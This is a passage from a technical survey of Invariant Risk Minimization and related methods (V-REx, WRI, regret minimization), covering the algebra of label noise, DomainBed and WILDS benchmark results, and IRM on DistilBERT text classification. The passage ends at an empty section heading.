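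They tested it on a version of Colored MNIST in which the digits 0, 1, 5 and 6 have 5% label noise and the others have 25%. To add covariate shift, they put 65% of the low-noise digits in the first training environment, 5% in the second and the rest in the test environment, keeping the environments equal in size. If all ten digits are equally common, a classifier that recognizes every digit correctly will still mismatch the label about 9% of the time in the first training environment and about 24% in the second.

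On a simplified version with only digit and color as inputs, the V-REx penalty was 0.0011 for a predictor that uses the digit and 0.0004 for one that uses the color, so it favored the wrong predictor. The WRI penalty was 0 for the digit predictor and 0.0008 for the color predictor. The next table shows test accuracy on the images, averaged over five runs.

| Method | Without covariate shift | With covariate shift |
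|---|---|---|
| ERM | 53.8% | 51.1% |
| IRM | 67.2% | 61.3% |
| V-REx | 67.4% | 58.2% |
| WRI | 75.1% | 74.7% |

WRI barely lost accuracy and came within about eight points of the roughly 82% that a perfect reader of digits would score under the shift. The drop for V-REx is well outside the random variation, but IRM's 5.9-point drop is not, since the standard errors of its two scores are 2.7 and 4.7. The researchers chose each method's settings with validation data from the test environment, so the table shows what the methods can achieve with help that a user would not normally have.

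WRI's advantage was smaller elsewhere. In the simulation with 20 features, it was 3.4 points ahead of the next-best method when the invariant features had the same distribution in every environment, but 0.7 points behind V-REx at the largest difference in means. If WRI gained mainly by correcting for the shift, its advantage should have grown as the shift did. On five collections of real images, WRI averaged 62.5%, compared with 62.0% for ERM, 61.0% for V-REx and 60.1% for IRM. IRM's deficit came almost entirely from DomainNet, one of the five collections.

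The density models can also flag inputs whose invariant features were rare in training. Wong and colleagues tested this by mixing mirrored digits into the test set and accepting false alarms on 20% of the normal ones. WRI's densities caught 36.7% of the mirrored digits, and the confidence scores of an IRM model caught 29.8%. Both are weak detectors, since random guessing would catch 20%.

Researchers are still studying reweighting. *Environment-Conditioned Tail Reweighting for Invariant Learning under Mixed Shifts* (2026) applies it to benchmark data that include demographic groups and groups defined by facial attributes.

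## What happens when environments differ in difficulty

Some environments are harder than others even for the best predictor, because their labels are noisier or they contain more inputs that are hard to predict. IRM allows for this in principle, since it requires the same classifier to be optimal in every environment but lets the remaining error differ. Risk Extrapolation (REx) pushes the risks of all training environments to be equal, so unequal difficulty hurts it more directly. But IRM's advantage depends on what else changes between the environments, and it largely disappears in classification tasks.

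### What REx minimizes

Minimizing the largest training risk protects a predictor against any mixture of the training environments, meaning any weighted average of them with positive weights. REx goes further by allowing negative weights. In Colored MNIST, color is wrong 10% of the time in one training environment and 20% in the other. Because risk is an average over the distribution, the risk in the test environment, where color is wrong 90% of the time, is exactly

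8 · (risk at 20%) − 7 · (risk at 10%).

A predictor with equal risks in training keeps that risk under any such extrapolation, whereas a small difference between the training risks grows eightfold.

Krueger and colleagues define two versions of the method in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*. Minimax REx takes the worst case over all weights that sum to 1 and are no lower than −k. With m training environments, this amounts to

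minimizing (1 + mk) · (largest Rₑ(f)) − k · Σₑ Rₑ(f).

At k = 0 this is the ordinary worst training risk. For larger k, the objective can improve when the risk in an easy environment goes up. V-REx, which they found simpler, more stable and more effective, penalizes the variance of the risks:

minimize Σₑ Rₑ(f) + λ · Var(R₁(f), …, R_m(f)).

λ sets the strength of the variance penalty, and λ = 0 gives ERM. Both versions force the risks to be exactly equal as k or λ approaches infinity.

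Equal risks can reveal the causes of the label. Krueger and colleagues prove this for linear models if the environments include interventions that hold each input at three different values. The two-input example, in which X₁ causes Y and X₂ is an effect of Y, shows why three are enough. If an intervention holds X₂ at the value x, the risk of the predictor aX₁ + bX₂ is

½[(a − 1)²s + s + b²x²].

Unless b = 0, at most two values of x give the same risk, so equal risk at three values rules out any weight on X₂. Holding X₁ at different values then forces a = 1 in the same way. The proof assumes that the label's noise never changes, so the middle term, s, must be the same in every environment.

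### The two-input example with unequal noise

In the original example, the noise does change. To see the consequences, write v₁ for the variance of X₁, v_Y for the variance of the label's noise and v₂ for the variance of the noise in X₂. The risk of aX₁ + bX₂ is then

½[(a + b − 1)²v₁ + (b − 1)²v_Y + b²v₂].

One training environment has v₁ = v_Y = 10 and the other has v₁ = v_Y = 20, with v₂ = 1 in both. V-REx penalizes "predict X₁" because its risks in the two environments differ (5 and 10). A linear predictor has equal risks only if the first two squares are both zero, which requires b = 1 and a = 0. This predictor is "predict X₂", which relies entirely on the spurious feature and has a risk of 0.5 in both environments.

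IRM rejects this predictor. Its derivative Gₑ is 1 in both environments, because the best coefficients on X₂ are 0.952 and 0.976, not 1.

V-REx does slightly worse than ERM here. ERM (pooled regression) puts a weight of 0.938 on X₂, and V-REx's variance penalty with λ = 10,000 raises it to 0.982. If an intervention holds X₂ at 100 while s = 10, the risk is about 4,400 for pooled regression and 5,010 for a predictor that outputs X₂ itself.

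Krueger and colleagues acknowledge that REx can't distinguish a model that fits an environment badly from an environment whose labels are noisy. They say IRM has the advantage when some environments are intrinsically harder, because IRM matches the average label given the features rather than the label's whole distribution.

Their algebra also shows that what REx selects depends on which variance changes. The same calculation makes IRM look worse than the original example does. The table starts from v₁ = v_Y = 10 and v₂ = 1, and shows what each method selects in the limit of a very strong penalty.

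| What changes between environments | REx selects | IRM selects |
|---|---|---|
| Noise in X₂ | X₁ | X₁ |
| Variance of X₁ | 0.09X₁ + 0.91X₂ | 0.09X₁ + 0.91X₂ |
| Noise in the label | X₂ | −0.11X₁ + X₂ |
| Variance of X₁ and noise in the label, in proportion | X₂ | X₁ |

The third row is the purest case of unequal difficulty, and IRM fails there too. The errors of −0.11X₁ + X₂ come only from X₁ and the noise in X₂, so the label's noise does not affect them. The best coefficient on this blend is 1 whatever the label's noise. Since all the variables are Gaussian, the average label given the blend is also the same in every environment, so the blend would satisfy IRM's constraint even with an unrestricted classifier. The blend's risk is 0.56, far below the risk of X₁. Adding more environments of this kind or a V-REx penalty would not help, because the blend has the same risk in all of them.

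A blend like this exists whenever the variance of X₁ is at least four times the noise variance of X₂. IRM succeeds in the original example because the variance of X₁ changes along with the label's noise, and this changes the best coefficient on every blend that includes X₂.

### The original synthetic tests

The tests on artificial data in which IRM did better than ICP used a version of this example with 20 inputs. Arjovsky and colleagues drew 1,000 examples from each of three environments, in which the standard deviation of the changing noise was 0.2, 2 or 5. They mixed the inputs in half of the eight settings, and also varied whether a hidden variable influences both the inputs and the label, and whether the changing noise is in the label or in its effects.

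The paper swaps two terms when it describes its noise settings. It calls the noise in the label "homoskedastic" (of constant variance) when that noise changes between environments, and "heteroskedastic" when it stays fixed. In the program that generates the data, the label's noise changes in the heteroskedastic settings, as the word implies. Krueger and colleagues also read the settings this way when they repeated the tests with REx.

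The table gives their results for the settings without a hidden variable or mixing. Each number is the average squared error of the estimated weights over seven runs. The last column gives results for a variant of REx that subtracts the label's variance from each environment's risk.

| Changing noise | Weights on | IRM | REx | REx minus label variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the effects | Causes | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.816 |
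| In the effects | Effects | 0.001 | 0.008 | 1.417 |
| In the label | Causes | 0.005 | 0.039 | 0.771 |
| In the label | Effects | 0.103 | 19.2 | 1.036 |

REx does about as well as IRM when the label's noise is constant and fails when it changes. Most of REx's error is unwanted weight on effects of the label, as the algebra predicts. IRM also loses accuracy when the label's noise changes, but its error remains small. These tests do not cover the case in which IRM fails, because they change the variance of the causes along with the label's noise, as in the last row of the previous table.

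Later comparisons also used tests of this type. Aubin, Słowik and colleagues (2021) proposed six small linear problems in *Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery*, and none of the three recent methods they tried solved all six. *When is invariance useful in an Out-of-Distribution Generalization problem?* (2020) evaluates IGA, a method that makes the training gradients of different environments alike, on four of these problems. It leaves out the other two because their label distribution given the invariant features changes between environments. Methods that need this whole distribution to stay fixed therefore face the same difficulty as REx.

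### Noisy labels in classification

IRM tolerates noise only if the noise leaves the average label unchanged. This is a natural assumption for a numerical label, where errors in both directions can cancel, but it cannot hold for a label with two classes. If a fraction m of the examples with a given feature value are positive, the variance of their labels is m(1 − m), so the noise cannot increase without changing m.

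In the two-bit model of Colored MNIST, shape and label are each +1 or −1. If 10% of labels are flipped in one environment and 25% in another, the best prediction from shape is 0.8 times the shape bit in the first and 0.5 times in the second, so no nonzero coefficient is right in both. A compromise coefficient of 0.65 has a summed risk of 0.58, compared with 1 for always predicting 0. But once λ exceeds about 22, which is far below the values commonly used on Colored MNIST, the compromise has a higher IRMv1 objective than always predicting 0.

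V-REx doesn't help, because a shape-based predictor has equal risks across environments only if its coefficient is zero. Colored MNIST has 25% label noise in every environment, so good results on it are no evidence that either method can handle unequal label noise.

Classification environments can differ in difficulty without violating IRM's constraint if they contain different shares of easy and hard examples. Weighted risk invariance addresses this case. Wong and colleagues found that V-REx fails here even with unlimited data, whereas IRM struggles only when data are limited.

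### Noise in the inputs

In *Invariant Correlation of Representation with Label*, Jin, Mu and colleagues (2024) argue that noise in the inputs can mislead both IRMv1 and V-REx. Their example is a photograph in which snow or water partly hides a dog. They added Gaussian noise to shape and color in the two-bit model. The noise had a mean of 0.2 and a variance of 0.01 in one training environment, and a mean of 0.1 and a variance of 0.02 in the other. Labels disagreed with shape 10% of the time in both environments.

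With an unlimited penalty weight, both methods returned the zero predictor, which has a loss of 0.50, compared with 0.1805 for the best invariant predictor on clean inputs. This happened because noise in an input shrinks the best coefficient on that input. The shape bit's best coefficient is 0.762 in one environment and 0.777 in the other, so the noise has made a previously invariant feature vary slightly between environments.

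The collapse is less alarming in practice than the loss of 0.50 suggests, because IRMv1 jumps to zero only when λ exceeds about 41 million. Jin and colleagues report a different problem when λ is between about 1,000 and that threshold: noisy training environments can make IRMv1 rely on color more than clean ones do.

Their method, ICorr, replaces the invariance penalty with the variance across environments of

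ρₑ = average of (prediction − average prediction) · label.

Noise that is independent of the label leaves ρₑ unchanged for a linear predictor. In the noisy two-bit example, ICorr finds the predictor with a loss of 0.1805. However, ρₑ is a covariance (Jin and colleagues call it a correlation), so it depends on how widely the features vary. In the example with two numerical inputs, ρₑ for "predict X₁" is 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. ICorr would therefore penalize the right predictor, as would MRI-v1, whose condition is almost the same.

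### Why noisier data need a larger penalty weight

Label noise makes the IRM constraint harder for IRMv1 to enforce, even where the constraint gives the right answer. The noisier the label is for a given X₁, the more a model can reduce its risk by using X₂, and the penalty at a fixed λ may not outweigh that gain.

Suppose the training environments of the two-input example have s = 100 and s = 200 instead of 10 and 20. The summed risk of pooled regression is now about 149 lower than that of "predict X₁", instead of 14 lower, but the penalty at the pooled solution rises only from 0.17 to 0.22. The λ needed to make "predict X₁" the better of the two therefore rises from about 82 to about 690. At λ = 1,000,000, the weight left on X₂ is about 0.07, roughly twice what it was before.

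Noise also makes the penalty harder to estimate. For "predict X₁", the standard error of the estimated derivative is s divided by the square root of the number of examples. With 1,000 examples per environment, that is 0.32 at s = 10 and 0.63 at s = 20. The true derivatives of the pooled regression are only +0.293 and −0.293, so sampling error can easily give "predict X₁", the right predictor, an estimated derivative larger in magnitude than the pooled regression's true one.

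*A call for better unit testing for invariant risk minimisation* (Xiao and Madhyastha, 2021) also reports scaling problems in IRMv1. It shows that small changes to the optimal regression can make IRMv1 unstable, and that IRMv1 can then generalize worse than ERM. A penalty weight that works on one dataset is therefore a poor guide for another with a different noise level.

### More than one invariant predictor

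Another difficulty with IRM is that if several predictors meet the constraint, it chooses the one with the lowest summed training risk, and that one may do worse in new environments. This problem doesn't come from the penalty or from limited data.

Kamath and colleagues construct an example with two inputs, here called U and V, that take the values −1, 0 and 1. The label is +1 or −1. U takes each of its values a third of the time in every environment. V is 0 with probability 1/3 + 2θ and takes each of the other values with probability 1/3 − θ, where θ lies between −1/6 and 1/3 and identifies the environment. The label depends on U and V together in a way that changes with θ, but its average given either one alone is always the same:

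average of Y given U = 0.3U, average of Y given V = 0.3V.

Both 0.3U and 0.3V are therefore invariant predictors. With half the squared error as the loss, each has a risk of ½ − 0.045 times the average square of its input. That average is 2/3 for U and 2/3 − 2θ for V, which gives

risk of 0.3U = 0.47, risk of 0.3V = 0.47 + 0.09θ.

The table shows two possible training environments and a new one.

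| Environment | How often V is 0 | Risk of 0.3U | Risk of 0.3V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training, θ = −0.1 | 13% | 0.470 | 0.461 |
| Training, θ = −0.05 | 23% | 0.470 | 0.466 |
| New, θ = 0.3 | 93% | 0.470 | 0.497 |

IRM picks 0.3V because it has the lower risk in both training environments. In the new environment, V is almost always 0, so the predictor is hardly better than always predicting 0, which has a risk of 0.5. More training environments with negative θ would not change the choice. Almost any two environments are enough to identify all the invariant predictors here, so the mistake isn't due to a lack of variety. A difference in difficulty between environments is a useful warning in this case, because it shows that V is informative less often in some than in others.

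A preference for equal risks helps in this case. V-REx ranks 0.3U above 0.3V once its λ exceeds about 2,700. Kamath and colleagues consider a stricter condition, that the features and the label together have the same distribution in every environment. This would also select U, but it is impossible to meet when label frequencies change. They conclude that the right kind of invariance depends on what is known about the possible environments. Unequal risks are a good reason to reject a predictor if the label's noise is constant but a feature may become uninformative, but not if the label's noise may change.

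### Subtracting a baseline

One remedy is to subtract a baseline rₑ from each environment's risk, as distributionally robust optimization can do. Arjovsky and colleagues suggest this for the worst-case goal itself. Without baselines, they have to limit the label's noise to a finite range, because otherwise every predictor would have an infinite worst-case risk.

The choice of baseline matters. Krueger and colleagues tried the variance of the label as the baseline. It didn't fix REx when the label's noise changed, and it ruined REx's good results when the noise was constant. The label's variance is a poor measure of difficulty because it includes the variation that the causes explain.

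In the two-input example, the label's variance is 2s, so subtracting it from the risks of "predict X₁" leaves −5 and −10, which are still unequal. With this baseline, V-REx with a very strong penalty would choose "always predict 0" or "predict 2X₁", which are equally bad.

The right baseline is half the variance of the label's noise, or s/2. Subtracting it from the risk leaves exactly 0 in both environments for "predict X₁", and V-REx then converges to that predictor as λ grows. The weight on X₂ is about 0.6/λ, which shrinks much faster than under IRMv1. But s/2 is the risk of the invariant predictor, which nobody knows before finding that predictor. An outside estimate of the noise, for example from repeated measurements of the same label, could provide the baseline instead.

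Another option is to learn the baseline during training. *Enforcing Predictive Invariance across Structured Biomedical Domains* (2020) proposes regret minimization, which trains two extra predictors for each environment on top of the shared representation Φ. One of them, fₑ, learns from environment e, and the other, f₋ₑ, learns from all the remaining environments. The penalty is the difference between their risks in e:

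regret of Φ in e = Rₑ(f₋ₑ ∘ Φ) − Rₑ(fₑ ∘ Φ).

Label noise that no predictor can remove raises both risks equally, so it cancels out of the regret. In the two-input example, a representation that keeps only X₁ has zero regret, since both predictors learn a coefficient of 1. A representation that keeps only X₂ has a total regret of just 0.017, because the best coefficients in the two environments are so close. The objective favors X₁ over X₂ only when the weight on the regret exceeds about 840. Learning the baseline therefore removes the bias against noisy environments, but the user still has to choose a penalty weight.

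## How IRM compares with ordinary training on benchmarks

On most benchmarks, IRM does about as well as ERM or worse. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, two of IRM's four authors, were among the first to show this, in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2021). The paper introduced DomainBed, a program that trains and tunes many methods under the same conditions. Earlier papers had used different datasets, networks and tuning procedures, so a new method could look better than ERM just because its inventors had tuned it more carefully.

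### DomainBed

DomainBed has seven image datasets with three to six environments each:

- Colored MNIST has the three environments of the original IRM experiment.
- Rotated MNIST has digits turned by six different angles.
- PACS, Office-Home and DomainNet show objects in different styles, such as photographs, clip art and sketches.
- VLCS combines photographs from four older collections.
- Terra Incognita uses the camera-trap images of Beery and colleagues, with one environment per location.

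Each environment serves once as the test environment while the methods train on the others. For every method and test environment, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tried 20 random combinations of settings, and they repeated the whole study three times. Comparing fourteen methods this way required training 58,000 models. On the five datasets not based on MNIST, they started from ResNet-50, a network with about 25 million parameters, pretrained on the ImageNet collection of labeled photographs.

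They compared three rules for choosing among the 20 combinations:

- **Training validation** picks the model with the best accuracy on held-out images from the training environments.
- **Leave one out** trains on all but one of the training environments, tests on the one left out, and picks the settings with the best average.
- **Oracle** picks the model with the best accuracy on held-out images from the test environment. A real user could not do this, so it only shows what a method could achieve with the right settings.

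The table gives the accuracy in percent, averaged over test environments.

| Dataset | ERM, training validation | IRM, training validation | ERM, leave one out | IRM, leave one out | ERM, oracle | IRM, oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 51.5 | 52.0 | 36.7 | 40.3 | 57.8 | 67.7 |
| Rotated MNIST | 98.0 | 97.7 | 97.7 | 97.0 | 97.8 | 97.5 |
| VLCS | 77.5 | 78.5 | 77.2 | 76.3 | 77.6 | 76.9 |
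| PACS | 85.5 | 83.5 | 83.0 | 81.5 | 86.7 | 84.5 |
| Office-Home | 66.5 | 64.3 | 65.7 | 64.3 | 66.4 | 63.0 |
| Terra Incognita | 46.1 | 47.6 | 41.4 | 41.2 | 53.0 | 50.5 |
| DomainNet | 40.9 | 33.9 | 40.6 | 33.5 | 41.3 | 28.0 |
| Average | 66.6 | 65.4 | 63.2 | 62.0 | 68.7 | 66.9 |

IRM is one to two points behind ERM on average, but almost all of this gap comes from DomainNet. Without that dataset, the two averages would be within 0.3 points of each other under all three rules.

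Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that none of the other methods beat ERM by more than one point on average. This is slightly too strong, because CORAL, which matches the means and covariances of features across environments, was 1.8 points ahead of ERM under the leave-one-out rule. None of the improvements over ERM was statistically significant. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz advise practitioners to use ERM or CORAL.

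A tie with ERM is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the tested version of IRM may be close to ERM. IRM with a penalty weight of zero is ERM, and Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out that most of the methods have settings under which they behave like ERM. The benchmark compares ERM with such a near-copy if the selection rule favors those settings.

### Colored MNIST in DomainBed

The Colored MNIST averages combine three different tests. In two of them, color usually matches the label in the test environment, and the training data include the environment with reversed colors. Color then matches the label in only 45% or 50% of the pooled training images, so it is nearly useless for prediction and ERM learns the digit's shape instead. IRM and ERM both score 72% to 73% on these two tests under the training-validation rule.

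Only the third test, in which the colors reverse at test time, poses the problem IRM was designed to solve. The first version of the study, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), covered nine methods and reported the following accuracies on that test.

| Selection rule | ERM | IRM |
|---|---|---|
| Training validation | 10.0% | 10.1% |
| Leave one out | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Oracle | 30.0% | 65.2% |

A model that looked only at color would score 10% here. IRM did no better under either rule that a real user could apply, even though the right settings were among the 20 tried. Choosing the penalty weight without test data is a known difficulty for IRM, and here it lowered accuracy by about 55 points. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz consider a method incomplete if it has no rule for choosing its settings.

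### WILDS

*WILDS* (2020) is a collection of ten datasets with shifts that occur in practice, such as new hospitals, countries or camera locations. It tunes IRM's penalty weight on a separate validation set for each dataset, in most cases drawn from environments in neither the training nor the test set. This selection rule is more realistic than DomainBed's oracle.

The table covers the six image and molecule datasets used to test IRM. Higher scores are better, and the numbers in brackets are standard deviations across runs.

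| Task | Measure | ERM | IRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal species in camera-trap photographs | Macro F1, which gives rare species equal weight | 31.0 (1.3) | 15.1 (4.9) |
| Tumors in tissue images | Accuracy | 70.3 (6.4) | 64.2 (8.1) |
| Genetic treatment of cells in microscope images | Accuracy | 29.9 (0.4) | 8.2 (1.1) |
| Properties of molecules | Average precision | 27.2 (0.3) | 15.6 (0.3) |
| Land use in satellite images | Accuracy in the worst region | 32.3 (1.3) | 30.0 (1.4) |
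| Wealth in satellite images | Correlation, worse of urban and rural areas | 0.45 (0.06) | 0.43 (0.07) |

IRM scores lower than ERM on all six tasks, and on three of them its score is 40% to 75% lower. The gaps for tumors and wealth are within the variation between runs. Since IRM becomes ERM as the penalty weight approaches zero, the large losses suggest that none of the weights tried was small enough for these tasks.

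A better method could have scored higher than ERM on these datasets. Adding data from the test environments to the training set raised ERM's accuracy from 29.9% to 39.8% on the cell images and from 32.3% to 48.6% on land use, so a single model can do well in both the old and the new environments.

### Comparisons from 2026

DomainBed and WILDS are now about six years old. More recent results are less uniform, and some of them favor IRM.

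Medina, Miñoza and Ibañez (2026), in *eXplaining to Learn (eX2L)*, tested IRM as a baseline for their method. They used a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and tried 20 random combinations of settings per method, as in DomainBed. Their datasets deliberately include misleading cues, such as the background in Waterbirds. In Spawrious, a set of synthetic dog pictures, each breed appears on different backgrounds in training and at test time. The worst group in the table is the combination of label and cue with the lowest accuracy.

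| Dataset | ERM, average | IRM, average | ERM, worst group | IRM, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 33.0% | 65.1% | 25.1% | 64.6% |
| Waterbirds | 62.9% | 89.2% | 23.7% | 84.4% |
| Spawrious, easy version | 91.0% | 93.0% | 84.1% | 86.2% |
| Spawrious, hard version | 77.4% | 64.7% | 54.9% | 35.2% |

The gains on the first two datasets are very large, but it is unclear how much of them comes from the penalty. ERM drew its training images at random, while IRM drew equally from each environment, which changes the mix of birds and backgrounds in training. Four other methods with the same sampling scored between 84.7% and 85.6% in the worst group of Waterbirds, slightly above IRM's 84.4%. ERM's score in that group varied by about 21 points between runs. Medina and colleagues also decided when to stop training using a score that includes worst-group accuracy, which requires knowing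 the cue in every validation image.

Sampling is a weaker explanation for the Colored MNIST results. CDANN used equal sampling but reached only 21.0% in the worst group, so equal sampling does not guarantee a good result.

IRM also did better than ordinary training in a test outside image recognition. *Domain Generalization for Time Series* (Yahia, Figliuzzi and colleagues, 2026) tested methods for predicting harmful vibrations of a drill bit from one minute of measurements at the surface. Each well was an environment, and six wells were used for training and validation and three for the test. The model was a small recurrent network with 64 units per layer and no broad pretraining. Compared with the ordinary model, IRM improved results by 8%, and an adversarial method that makes features from different wells hard to tell apart improved them by 10%.

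This is encouraging because the data come from real drilling, but the three test wells belong to only two oil fields. Yahia and colleagues chose a penalty weight of 1 from five values between 0.01 and 1,000, and set the rest of the architecture to suit the adversarial method.

### Whether the benchmarks contain the right kind of shift

One explanation for IRM's poor record is that most benchmarks do not contain the problem it solves. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz remark in the first version of their study that Colored MNIST is the only one of the seven datasets in which the environment affects how the label depends on the image. In the others, the pictures differ in style or angle between environments. This is covariate shift, under which IRM offers little advantage over ERM. Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *DeconDTN-Toolkit*, treating domain generalization and spurious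 correlation as different kinds of shift.

The oracle results fit this explanation well. With the best available settings, IRM was 9.9 points ahead of ERM on Colored MNIST and behind it on every other dataset. The 2026 results on Colored MNIST and Waterbirds also fit the explanation, subject to the reservations above.

But the explanation does not account for two results. It predicts that IRM and ERM will perform equally well under covariate shift, yet IRM was less than half as accurate as ERM on the cell images. It also predicts that IRM will do better wherever a misleading cue changes, but IRM did far worse than ERM on the hard version of Spawrious, which has such a cue.

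Even a pure covariate shift in the pixels can change how the label depends on the features a network has learned, as with the cow on the beach. Some WILDS datasets may therefore contain more of the shift relevant to IRM than their descriptions suggest. In the camera-trap data, for instance, both the background and the frequency of each species vary between cameras.

### Whether there are too few environments

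Theory gives good reason to suspect that DomainBed has too few training environments for IRM. In the linear model of Rosenfeld and colleagues, IRM needs more environments than there are spurious features, and DomainBed provides between two and five.

A shortage of training environments is unlikely to explain most of the results on WILDS. The three tasks on which IRM did worst gave it 33 experimental batches of cell images, animal photographs from over 200 cameras, and over 40,000 groups of structurally similar molecules to train on. Colored MNIST, where IRM can succeed, has two training environments.

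However, more environments do not help much if each is small. Every batch of cell images contains only one sample of each of 1,139 treatments, so the data give little information about how the appearance of any one treatment varies within a batch. The penalty is an average over each environment, and its estimate becomes noisier as the number of examples per environment falls. WILDS therefore suggests that adding environments is not enough for IRM to work, though it might still work with many environments that each contain plenty of data.

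Training environments that are too similar to one another would be a different problem, but neither benchmark measures whether they differ in the ways IRM needs. The large drops in ERM's accuracy on WILDS show only that the test environments differ from the training ones.

### Whether training fails

If the penalty were merely useless, IRM would match ERM. It often does worse, which suggests that the penalty interferes with learning.

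The hard version of Spawrious gives the clearest comparison. In the worst group, IRM scored 35.2% and ERM scored 54.9%. With the same network and sampling, three other methods that penalize differences between environments scored about the same as ERM, between 53.7% and 55.4%. All the methods faced the same type of shift and the same number of environments, so IRM's low score must come from its own penalty or its settings.

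IRM's results on DomainNet also varied widely. Their standard error was 2.8 points under training validation and 5.1 under the oracle rule, compared with 0.1 for ERM. IRM even scored lower under the oracle rule (28.0%) than under training validation (33.9%). DomainBed's oracle always takes the model from the end of training, so IRM may have got worse as training went on, but with standard errors this large the difference could be due to chance.

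IRM's largest losses in the two benchmarks also came on datasets with many possible labels. DomainNet has 345 classes, the camera-trap data 182 species, the cell images 1,139 treatments, and the molecules 128 yes-or-no labels. On the datasets with 65 classes or fewer, IRM was never more than about six points behind ERM under the rules that do not use test data. IRMv1 multiplies all the outputs of a network by one number, and a constant prediction has no penalty, so it is plausible that a harder classification task makes training more likely to get stuck near one. The pattern covers only a few datasets, and Spawrious, which has a handful of dog breeds, does not fit it.

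In *Against All Likelihood*, published in November 2026, Lopez-Paz also blames optimization. The paper states that the empirical evidence for IRM as a superior alternative to ERM "was limited", citing DomainBed and the critiques by Rosenfeld, Kamath and their colleagues. It gives two reasons. The first is that the IRM problem is non-convex and hard to compute, which forced people to use approximations such as IRMv1. The second is that a label carries only a few bits of information, so many different representations can explain the same labels.

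The paper does not test these arguments, though they come from someone who knows the method well. The argument about labels seems the weaker of the two. Colored MNIST has only two classes, so each label carries at most one bit, yet IRM can still find the digit's shape when its settings are right. Cai, Cheng and colleagues (2026) share the concern about optimization. For *RMBRec*, a recommendation system for online shops, they chose a penalty like that of REx because they considered it more stable and efficient to optimize than IRMv1.

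Better optimization would not solve the problem of model selection. On Colored MNIST with reversed colors, training produced good models, but the selection rules did not pick them. Even with a perfect optimizer, researchers would still have to choose the penalty weight.

### Whether pretraining makes IRM unnecessary

Another possibility is that a network pretrained on broad data already has good features, which leaves IRM little to improve. DomainBed gives this some support, since replacing ResNet-18 with the larger ResNet-50 improved ERM by 3.7 points on average, about four times CORAL's lead over ERM under training validation. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz hypothesize that, among networks pretrained on ImageNet, accuracy on ImageNet is the main influence on accuracy in new environments. But both ResNets were pretrained, so the comparison shows the benefit of a better network rather than of pretraining.

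Researchers do not fully understand why ERM does so well. *An Empirical Investigation of Domain Generalization with Empirical Risk Minimizers* examined many ERM models on three popular datasets. The standard theory, which relates the error in a new environment to how much that environment differs from the training data, did not closely account for the models' accuracy.

Several results show that pretraining on ImageNet does not solve the problem by itself. The ERM model of Medina and colleagues started from a pretrained ResNet-50 and was still wrong about three quarters of the time in the worst groups of Waterbirds and Colored MNIST. ERM and IRM can also perform about equally well without pretraining. They are 0.3 points apart on Rotated MNIST, where DomainBed trains a small network from scratch. IRM's gain on the drilling data, where there was no broad pretraining, fits the pretraining explanation,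 but it is weak evidence because the task differs from the image benchmarks in so many other ways.

ImageNet is small by the standards of 2026, and none of these comparisons uses a model pretrained on images or text from across the web. For such models, Lopez-Paz discusses a stronger version of the argument, the "scaling hypothesis", which holds that with enough data, the training set would cover every correlation in every environment, and the model would need no explicit principle of invariance. Lopez-Paz replies that the world keeps producing new environments, so some of a model's inputs will always be unlike its training data. The image model CLIP lost most of its accuracy on camera-trap images from another continent, which gives the reply some support. This result shows that models can still fail in new environments after broad pretraining, but it doesn't show that IRM would prevent such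 failures. To test that directly, researchers could train the same large model with and without the penalty, on data in which a misleading cue reverses, and choose the settings without looking at the test environment.

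## IRM in text classification and language models

Grunenwald and colleagues ran a small version of such a test on text. They froze DistilBERT, a pretrained language model with about 66 million parameters, and trained a linear layer on top of it, once with ERM and once with IRMv1. DistilBERT converts each text into 768 numbers, and the linear layer predicts the label from them. Both methods adjust the same weights, so any difference in the results comes from the training objective.

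### Planted cues in reviews, news and film plots

The model had to predict whether an Amazon book review is helpful, which of four topics a news article covers, or whether a film plot belongs to a thriller or a romance. Each dataset has between 87,000 and 128,000 texts. Grunenwald and colleagues created a misleading cue in three ways:

- **Label-generated feature.** They inserted a word such as "moon" or "sun" before common words like "the" and "of". It matched the label in 70% of texts in one training environment and 90% in the other. They also made 20% of the training labels wrong, so that the real content would not be an easier guide than the inserted word.
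- **Confounding.** A hidden variable influenced the label in the same way in both environments. The inserted word revealed this variable with an error rate of 1% in one environment and 10% in the other.
- **Selection bias.** They inserted nothing and kept texts selectively. For example, long romances and short thrillers made up 70% of the film plots in one environment and 90% in the other.

They then reversed the cue completely in the test environment. The table gives the accuracy there.

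| Origin of the cue | Reviews, ERM | Reviews, IRM | News, ERM | News, IRM | Plots, ERM | Plots, IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label-generated | 11.7% | 67.2% | 41.7% | 79.8% | 14.7% | 72.8% |
| Confounding | 50.1% | 63.8% | 24.4% | 69.9% | 62.2% | 69.1% |
| Selection bias | 54.4% | 72.1% | 75.6% | 83.6% | 20.9% | 70.1% |

IRM did better in all nine settings, by 6.9 to 58.1 points. It did worse, by 2.2 to 11.7 points, on held-out texts from the training environments, because it did not rely on a cue that still worked there.

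Grunenwald and colleagues also varied how much the cue's reliability differed between the training environments. When the reliability is the same in every environment, IRM behaves like ERM. A small difference was often enough for IRM to help, and larger differences tended to help more. Small differences were probably enough partly because the datasets were large. With 40,000 reviews per environment, the standard error of a reliability near 85% is only about 0.2 percentage points, so IRM could detect differences that would be lost in a small dataset.

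Part of IRM's advantage over ERM comes from label noise that the researchers added. With label-generated cues in the news articles and no label noise, ERM scored 80.7% in the test environment, and IRM scored between 67.7% and 80.9% depending on λ. With 25% noise, ERM fell to 30.9%, while IRM scored between 76.6% and 80.5%. On the other two datasets, IRM was ahead even with clean labels, but by less than with noisy ones.

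They chose λ = 100 from four values by comparing accuracy in the test environment, which a user could not do. This matters little for label-generated features and selection bias, where IRM beat ERM by at least 19 points at all four values on every dataset with 20% label noise. For confounding, however, ERM beat IRM in the same search at every λ, noise level and dataset, although the paper describes IRM as consistently better. ERM also scored far higher in the search than in the main results (75.2% against 50.1% on the reviews), so the two experiments probably differed in some unstated way. Until somebody explains the discrepancy, the three gains under confounding are less certain than the other six.

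### Gender and actors' names

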